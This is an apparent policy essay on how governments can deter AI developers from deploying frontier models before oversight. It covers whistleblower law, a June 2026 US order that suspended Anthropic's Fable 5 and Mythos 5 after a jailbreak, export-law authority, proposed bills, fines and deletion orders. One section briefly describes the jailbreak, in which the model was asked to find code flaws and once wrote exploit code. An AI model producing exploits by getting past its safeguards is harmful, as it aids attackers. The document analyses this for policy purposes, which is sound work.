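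Most of a company's staff are outside this group, though California's general whistleblower law still covers them. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from its protections and cut the maximum penalty for breaking its reporting rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's law had no whistleblower protections when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026.

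A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from an employee who has mishandled information. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

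The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Either way, the case shows a limit of SB 53. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients for employees' concerns, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have less protection than an employee who takes it to the attorney general. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious because they cannot see the evidence either.

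Governments could question employees directly instead of waiting for one to come forward. Clymer and colleagues suggest that officials interview or survey technical staff and continually test the models that developers use internally. An employee who answers an official's routine question takes a smaller personal risk than one who decides alone to report the company. Routine interviews would also make it harder for managers to work out who had raised a concern.

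### Rivals, thieves and the government itself

The risk of helping rivals and thieves is a good argument against publishing everything, but officials can receive a report without publishing it.

Merger control has worked this way for decades. The government does not publish individual merger notices, and nobody can obtain them through a freedom of information request. It does publish yearly totals by deal size, which Wollmann used to study the system from outside. California has copied much of this arrangement. Its public records law exempts incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of risk from internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to those summaries to staff who need them. From January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymous yearly summary of incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company was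 involved in an incident.

When a developer publishes a document under SB 53, it may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. It must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators can then check the full version if they suspect that the developer removed more than necessary.

Confidential reports could still be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems could attract attackers. Officials can reduce this risk by requiring less detail. To start the waiting period, a company would only need to report that a model exists, broadly what it can do and when staff will start using it. A thief would learn little from such a notice. Inspectors could examine more sensitive information at the company's premises.

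Developers already share some dangerous findings with the government. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) addresses weaknesses that the two companies' research found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The companies had told the government about these weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

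Days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. If the NSA made its request because of what the companies had disclosed, a developer with a similar finding might see the request as a reason not to disclose it. The exchange is more encouraging for the public, because officials could object while the details were still secret.

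Secrecy of this kind may not last. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival can make the same discovery a few months later, officials have only those months to prepare.

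## Orders to stop or withdraw a model

Early warning helps only if officials can act on it. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market about a day after it heard of a problem with them. Anthropic had announced the release and told the government about it beforehand, so the episode shows that a government can reverse a deployment it knows about. It is weak evidence about whether the threat of such an order would deter a developer from using a model in secret.

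### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government the planned date several times and officials had not objected.

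Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

| Date and Washington time | Event |
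|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| Friday, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | A letter from the Commerce Department arrives |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
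| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 begins to return |

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, access either model in any country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model last replied just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later the script received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

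The worldwide shutdown was intentional. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised what the letter meant and called Lutnick back, Lutnick told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The government made essentially the same demand twice that Friday, with different results. The first demand's 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm with both models still available. The second demand came in a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Both models were unavailable less than five hours after the letter arrived. The jailbreak had not become more dangerous that afternoon, so the legal threat probably made the difference. Threats between states over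 a fait accompli usually fail, but a state can't make another state's refusal a crime, as a government can with a company's. Anthropic was also unusually willing to comply, since it had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe models.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks's position was that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

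Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller, a technique that consists essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, and found that several could identify the same flaws and all could write the same exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

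Anthropic has the better evidence about what this jailbreak unlocked, because outsiders can run the older models on the same code. But officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to a second motive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

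The Post describes a step by Anthropic that looks more like a fait accompli than the release of Fable 5 does. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. When the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm, it quickly did so, according to a source close to the company. Nothing in the report shows that managers expected an objection and wanted to act before officials could raise it, but according to the Post the longer list damaged officials' trust in the company.

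The two sides also describe the repair differently. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, had judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were generally strong but this gap remained.

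### An export law used as an off switch

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

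Neither fits well. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including citizens of American allies.

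The department's best reply is probably that a rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called "distillation". If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

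Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

A company may obey an order even if it thinks the order is unlawful. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully violates the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, so Anthropic's managers would have risked prison if they had defied the order and their lawyers had been wrong about the law. French police had a similar effect on Uber when they detained two of its executives after fines had failed. But a developer that has studied the June case could prepare a lawsuit in advance and ask a judge for an injunction the same evening, so the next order on the same legal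 basis may be less effective.

### The terms of restoration

Officials reportedly at first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no model can meet that standard, and Anthropic had said so when it released Fable 5. If the government had kept that demand, cooperation would not have ended the suspension.

The government eventually settled for less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

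In his 30 June letter, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of promises, including early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for government research. The 2 June executive order had made early access voluntary.

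In the letter, Commerce also "reserves the right" to reconsider if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Schelling's point about assurance applies here, because a company has more reason to comply if it knows what will end the pressure. In June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent the department a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what criteria it would use to lift the order, who would decide and when. Their questions are a reasonable checklist for any future shutdown order, which could answer all three in its first paragraph.

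### What makes an order credible

A developer will take the threat of reversal seriously if it believes the authority can and will carry it out. The June case met some of the conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What it requires | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law that clearly covers the model and the order | Doubtful, but enough to secure obedience |
| Technical means | A way to switch the model off and check that it stays off | Strong for public access, weaker for internal use |
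| Speed | An order before reversal becomes too costly | About a day after the first warning |
| Willingness to bear the cost | Officials who will accept angry customers, allies and investors | High toward Anthropic, uncertain toward others |
| Assurance | Known terms on which the order will end | Almost none at first, and partial at the end |

Anthropic could block all users within hours but could not block only foreigners. An authority that can order only a complete shutdown may hesitate to act on a modest risk. If rules required developers to be able to remove a single capability, or to stop accepting new customers while existing ones kept their access, officials could slow a model's spread during an investigation without cutting off every hospital and bank that used it.

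The order also applied mainly to the product. It required a licence for foreigners, so its terms did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models in their own research. An authority trying to prevent a fait accompli by internal deployment would most need to stop that use. Outsiders would need inspectors or access to the company's computer logs to confirm that it had stopped, because they could not tell by sending the model a greeting every minute. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She thinks tests tied to a release are likely to be rushed because companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly.

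The government acted quickly through luck as well as preparation. Its testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, but an investor's researchers found the jailbreak, and the investor's chief executive happened to have a call scheduled with the White House. Acting on the third day also limited the disruption, because customers had hardly begun to depend on Fable 5 and most could go back to the model they had used the week before.

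The administration's willingness to act is the hardest condition to generalise from. It had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of the company's models, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. In the dispute over xAI's turbines, the Justice Department sided with xAI and cited the military's need for the company's model. A developer on good terms with the White House could conclude from these two cases that the threat does not apply to it.

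Some evidence suggests that other companies took notice anyway. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. It might have agreed without Anthropic's example, since it was already working with the government on the model. But one person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House," and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

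### Europe's powers

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the article has let the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model, and it can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of issuing an order. If the provider fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

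This procedure gives a developer more assurance than Lutnick's letter did, because the law describes the steps and the EU's courts can review the result. It may also be slower, since a provider could keep its model on the market for months while the Commission sends questions, then evaluates the model, then offers dialogue, if the Commission is unwilling to act sooner.

Withdrawing a model from the market is straightforward when customers use it over the internet, but much less so when a company uses it only for its own research. Even a valid recall order cannot retrieve copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. An American developer could also leave the European market and keep operating elsewhere, though it would lose its European revenue.

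### Bills in Congress

The US government has no statute written for stopping an AI model. Several proposals from 2026 would create one or make it easier to know when to act.

| Proposal | Status | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | An emergency authority, with audits and incident reports |
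| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | The government could demand proof of reasonable care and block unsafe models |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 18 September | Developers would have to give the NSA access before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | A ban on superintelligent AI and its listed precursors |

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to creating a standing power to reverse a developer's fait accompli. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability and up to $20 million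 a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill has two gaps that matter for a fait accompli. It covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not apply to a model that a developer kept for its own research. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have applied to the event its sponsors were responding to.

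The bill's size thresholds could also exclude new models. A system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted and had earned nothing the year before, so the bill would have covered it only if regulators counted it as a new version of an older system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules and might fix this, but legislators could fix it more reliably by basing the test on the company's total revenue.

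The bill's lead sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill would have better prospects than most if it had to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act would create several duties that help officials discover problems, and would give them an emergency power to respond. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as still mainly a "visibility bill". As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding certain duties of their own, so a weak federal power could replace stronger state ones. In November, one of its sponsors proposed preserving state laws that offer more protection.

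Negotiators on the Senate draft want to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put the burden of explanation on the developer, which knows far more about its model than the government does.

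The American AI Security Act would mainly help officials learn about a model sooner. Compulsory NSA access before release would have given the government a chance to object to Fable 5 before anyone depended on it, but the government had at least some access without that requirement and missed the jailbreak.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid the most dangerous AI systems and pause advanced AI development. Regulators would not need to foresee each release, and the ban would cover secret training as well as products, but someone would still have to detect and stop violations. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's list of precursor traits would cover systems already in use. If so, enforcement would begin with a much larger reversal than the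 one in June, because people have built far more around those systems than they had around Fable 5.

### The companies' own proposals

Amodei published an essay on AI policy two days before the suspension. He called for mandatory tests, run by a qualified third party, for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's later proposal to California would let a court block deployment at the state's request.

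OpenAI's proposal also includes outside evaluation, but the evaluator could not block a model. The company had criticised the government's control over access to GPT-5.6 and did not want that control to "become the long-term default", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

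An evaluator without a veto still has some influence. A damning report could frighten customers and insurers, and lawyers could use it in court if the model later hurt someone. Without a veto, the evaluator also can't keep a useful model off the market out of excessive caution or political spite. The June suspension makes this a serious argument against a veto, because the government used a disputed finding to shut down a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

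A developer attempting a fait accompli has already accepted that someone will object. If the evaluator can only publish its objection, the strategy still looks worthwhile to the developer. Under Anthropic's version, the developer would also have to expect an order to stop or withdraw the model.

A court seems a better place for that power than a single cabinet secretary. The authority would have to present evidence and the developer could answer it, so an order would be harder to use as a political weapon. But a trial could take too long. In the earlier example, the authority had eight weeks to act, so a nine-week trial would make the power useless. A judge would therefore need to be able to freeze a model's spread for a few weeks while the two sides argued, and the freeze would need to end automatically if the authority failed to make its case.

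### Fines beside revenue

Some laws give no power to stop a model and rely on fines instead. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of the proposed fines look very small compared with that revenue, which is about $185 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time in which Anthropic takes in that much |
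|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, lacking a shutdown capability | $2 million a day | 16 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 2.6 hours of each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

New York's $1 million fine is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Comparing the fine with revenue understates the burden, because a company may already have promised that money to suppliers, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. To avoid a fine of this size, a developer might file a form on time, since filing costs little, but it won't give up a valuable model.

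The daily penalty for defying a shutdown order is larger, but a large developer could still afford it for a while. A model that brought in more than 11% of Anthropic's revenue would take in more than $20 million a day, so on revenue alone the company could pay the full penalty and still come out ahead. But a company that openly defied a federal order would have much more to fear than the daily penalty, including lost government contracts and a court order backed by the threat of prison. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would work better than a fixed sum because it would grow with the company.

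### Illumina and Grail

Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, risked a penalty based on turnover in a case that closely resembled a fait accompli. In 2020 it agreed to buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer, for about $7 billion. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2021. EU law forbids companies to complete a merger during such a review, but Illumina completed this one in August.

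Illumina argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and that the agreement would expire before the review ended. The Commission blocked the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, the maximum allowed, 10% of its turnover, and fined Grail €1,000 for its role.

The Commission found that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and had considered the profit it could make by going ahead even if it later had to give Grail up. A developer deciding whether to act first would make the same kind of calculation, but the AI cases lack such evidence of intent. The threat of losing 10% of turnover did not deter Illumina, perhaps because its lawyers thought the fine would not stand.

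In September 2024 the EU's highest court agreed that the Commission should not have reviewed the deal. Grail had no European sales, and the merger was too small to require review under EU rules or those of the countries that had referred it. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

But Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, under pressure from both the Commission and the FTC, which had also ordered it to undo the deal. Its win therefore came too late for it to keep Grail. This was an uncomfortable success for regulators because it came partly from an order that the Commission had no authority to make.

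The separation took less than three years, compared with 17 for El Paso Natural Gas. One likely reason is that the Commission had ordered Illumina in October 2021 to keep Grail separate, with its own management, while the review continued. This kept the two businesses from integrating, which made the merger easier to undo. A similar order for an AI model could let a developer keep serving existing users but bar it from training other models on the new model's output. There would then be less to undo if the authority later won.

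The Commission's weak point was jurisdiction, as was the US government's in June. The Commission had stretched a referral rule to cover a small deal, and the Commerce Department stretched export law to cover an internet service. A company that believes it has found a gap in the law may think even a large fine is unlikely, so legislators can strengthen deterrence by stating plainly which models an authority may stop.

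### Ordering a company to delete its model

In several privacy cases, the FTC has gone further than withdrawal and ordered companies to destroy models they built with data they should not have had. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them.

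A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial images and the models built from them, and not to use facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. The FTC said Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

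Deletion orders are meant to keep a company from profiting from a violation, which an ordinary fine may not achieve. In the earlier worked example, a developer that acted first kept 30% of a model's value after a reversal. With a 40% chance of reversal, acting first was worth 55.6 and asking permission was worth 55. If a deletion order reduced the 30% to nothing, acting first would be worth only 44.8. With a 20% chance of reversal, acting first would be worth 66.4 even with deletion, which is still more than asking permission. Deletion therefore adds the most to deterrence when the authority is already fairly likely to reverse the developer's move.

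A frontier developer ordered to delete a model would probably keep its engineers' knowledge, and perhaps a successor that the deleted model had helped to train. Before its settlement, Everalbum had closed its app and begun selling facial recognition as Paravision. It said its newest model used none of the app's photos, so the order did not end the business that those photos had helped it build.

An order could also cover a model's successors. The FTC's orders covered both data and the algorithms that companies derived from it, and a law could go one step further and cover models trained on a forbidden model's output. That would make internal deployment riskier, because the developer could lose several generations of work. But inspectors would have to trace which models had contributed to which, and where AI writes most of a company's code, almost everything the company makes may have some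 connection to the model it was supposed to delete. An order limited to models trained directly on the forbidden model's output would let the developer keep some of what it gained from that model, but a court could enforce it.

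## How deterrence can backfire

A developer that could lose several generations of models to a deletion order has a strong reason to ask permission first. But it could instead protect itself by acting before the rule takes effect, by learning less about its own models, or by moving to another country. If it expects to suffer whether or not it complies, it has no reason to comply.

### Acting before the rules tighten

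Hastey used a formal model to study how shifts in power affect the timing of faits accomplis. In the model, a rising state and a declining state dispute territory. In each round, the declining state can attack or offer a share, and the rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize a share at some loss to itself. The rising state often does better by waiting, because it will later be strong enough to take more without provoking a war. The faster its power grows, the more it gains by waiting. The largest change comes when its rise ends and it has nothing more to wait for.

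Hastey compared this model with two of China's disputes. In the South China Sea, China was involved in about three incidents a year in the early 2000s and about 20 a year by 2009. It then built artificial islands on contested reefs and armed them. In the East China Sea, it did not try to seize the Senkaku Islands. Hastey attributes the difference partly to China having gained much more power relative to the Philippines and Vietnam than relative to Japan and the United States. The other reason Hastey gives is that a seizure in the East China Sea would have been riskier and more expensive. Japan patrolled the waters regularly, the United States had publicly promised to help defend the islands, and the deeper sea made island-building more expensive.

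China may have held back there because the likely consequences deterred it, or because it was waiting until it was stronger. Hastey leans toward the first explanation but accepts that both fit the evidence, and warns that the United States could start an unnecessary conflict by assuming that China is waiting when it has in fact been deterred. An authority could make the same mistake about a developer that has followed every rule so far.

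A developer that expects stricter rules differs from Hastey's rising state, because its position is about to get worse. China's territorial disputes, which Fravel (2007) studies in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, are a closer match. China had been involved in 23 of these disputes since 1949 and had used force in six. Fravel finds that most of its uses of force followed a decline in its bargaining power, which depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how much military power it can use there. Leaders who expect their position to weaken have a reason to seize land while they still can.

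Frontier developers may have reasons both to wait and to hurry. They gain influence as more people and government departments depend on their models, but waiting also exposes them to new laws. The reason to hurry is probably stronger when a model is nearly finished and a new rule is about to take effect.

The earlier worked example shows how much a developer might spend to finish a model before a stricter law applies. Asking permission was worth 55, and acting first was worth 71.8 with a 20% chance of reversal and 39.4 with a 60% chance. Suppose legislators announce that a new law will raise the chance from 20% to 60% in six months. Once the law applies, the developer will ask permission. But if it can finish a model before then and the law exempts models already in use, acting first is still worth 71.8. The developer would gain by spending up to 16.8, the difference between 71.8 and 55,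 to finish early, or by cutting its safety tests short.

The exemption for existing models causes most of this problem. New York City's 2018 limit on ride-hailing vehicles had a similar exemption for those already on the road. If the new law also covered existing models, a developer that rushed would soon face the higher chance of reversal anyway. Legislators can give these models extra time to comply without exempting them permanently. Duties that continue after release also reduce the gain from rushing. New York State's duty to report incidents begins in January 2027, and a developer can't escape it by releasing a model in December 2026.

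### Knowing less and reporting less

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that does not look for incidents or dangerous abilities will discover fewer of them.

Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer must report the ability and loses 40 through delays and fines. Testing therefore costs 9 on average (1 + 0.2 × 40). If the law punishes only developers that hide what they know, a developer that skips the test pays nothing.

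The law could also punish a developer for a danger it failed to test for. If such dangers come to light 30% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 150 before testing became the cheaper choice, since 0.2 × 0.3 × 150 is 9. But if a developer that reports promptly loses only 10, testing costs 3 on average, and a penalty above 50 is enough. The authority can therefore get the same tests with a much smaller penalty if it treats honest reports more gently. These numbers are invented, but any rule that penalizes developers for the dangers they find and report discourages testing to some degree.

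An authority can also require the test and treat a missing result as a bad one, so that a developer gains nothing by not knowing the result. OpenAI did something similar when it treated its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability as a bad result.

Promises create the same problem as tests. California lets a company write the safety framework it must follow, so the easiest way to avoid complaints like the Midas Project's is to promise less in the next version. The state could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for every framework.

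### Moving somewhere more permissive

A company cannot easily escape a rule on models sold in a country by moving abroad, because it would also have to give up its customers in that country. Moving works better against a rule on models trained or used in a country, since a developer could train a model abroad, use it there for research and never sell it in the country with the rule. Relocation therefore helps a developer most when its fait accompli is internal deployment.

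Moving to another jurisdiction is slow and expensive, since a frontier developer needs large data centres, a lot of electricity and staff who are willing to go. A developer may therefore get more from threatening to leave than from leaving. An authority can test the threat by asking where the developer would get its chips and power.

A company can benefit from a second location without moving entirely. When xAI expanded from Memphis into Mississippi, it gained a second set of officials who might agree with it, though the expansion doesn't show that it chose Mississippi to avoid Tennessee's rules.

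If a developer leaves the jurisdiction, the authority loses its inspectors' access and its best chance of hearing from employees, so it may know less about the model than it would have under a weaker rule. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on similar rules, but that will be difficult if one of them wants the jobs and tax revenue a developer would bring.

### Punishing companies that complied

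A gunman who threatens to shoot if his captive takes another step is also promising not to shoot if the captive stands still. Schelling pointed out that the threat fails without the promise, because a captive who expects to be shot anyway may as well run. Patell and Guest (2026) describe the same two requirements in *Demonstrating Restraint*: a credible threat against those who defect and credible restraint toward those who cooperate.

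**False alarms** weaken the promise even when officials act honestly. Suppose five in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models are safe. If officials retest the flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's, only about a fifth of the models that fail both will be safe. The second test would miss some dangerous models, but it is worth running before a permanent order if officials can limit a model's spread in the meantime.

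Mistakes like these make asking permission less valuable. Suppose the authority in the earlier example might approve a model and later withdraw approval by mistake, leaving the developer with 30% of the model's value. Every ten percentage points of that risk lower the value of asking by 4.9. If a developer that acts first faces a 60% chance of reversal, asking is worth 15.6 more than acting first without this risk. A risk of mistaken withdrawal above about 32% would make acting first worth more.

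**Orders based on weak evidence** also make people less willing to report problems. After the disputed suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, anyone who finds a flaw in a partner's model knows that officials could take the model off the market if they hear about it. Some may decide to tell only the developer. Developers also can't learn how to avoid another order without knowing why officials issued the last one.

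**Selective enforcement** undermines both the threat and the promise. A company with friends in government might put its chance of reversal at 5%, which would make acting first worth about 84, so it would have little to fear from acting without permission. A company that officials dislike might expect to lose its model whether or not it complies, so it would gain little by asking.

### Assurances that an authority can give

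An authority can make compliance safer without giving up its power to stop a dangerous model.

| Assurance | What the authority promises | What keeps it from protecting a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review time | An answer within, say, 30 days, after which the developer may go ahead | The clock stops while the developer owes information |
| Safe harbour for early reporting | No fine for a danger that the developer reports promptly | The authority can still restrict the model, and can punish false reports and deliberate violations |
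| Reasons | A written account of the evidence and of what would end the order | A confidential annex holds details that could help an attacker |
| Appeal | A hearing before a judge within days | A temporary freeze stays in force until the judge decides |

Safe harbours are the most open to abuse. A developer might take less care if it knows that reporting promptly will spare it a fine. But fines did little to deter the developer in the worked example, while the chance of losing the model did a lot. An authority that waives the fine but keeps the power to withdraw the model therefore gives up the weaker threat in return for information it might never have received.

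These promises need to be in a law that courts can enforce, because an official's informal promise doesn't bind a successor.

Automatic penalties are hard to combine with such assurances. Under the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Patell and Guest discuss, any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a significant violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A way to halt the penalty protects the accused against a false alarm, but a powerful offender may use it to escape. In domestic law, letting a judge suspend an automatic penalty within days would be a reasonable compromise, because a developer has much less influence over a court than a major power has over the Security Council.

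### When a state stands behind the developer

A company normally has to obey a court, but a foreign government does not. If a government treats a developer as a national asset, a foreign authority's order to that developer can lead to a dispute between states, with the same risk of escalation as some land grabs.

This can happen even if the state doesn't control the company. Patell and Guest note that the US military has awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that foreign governments may believe the companies' links to the state are closer than they are. After DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

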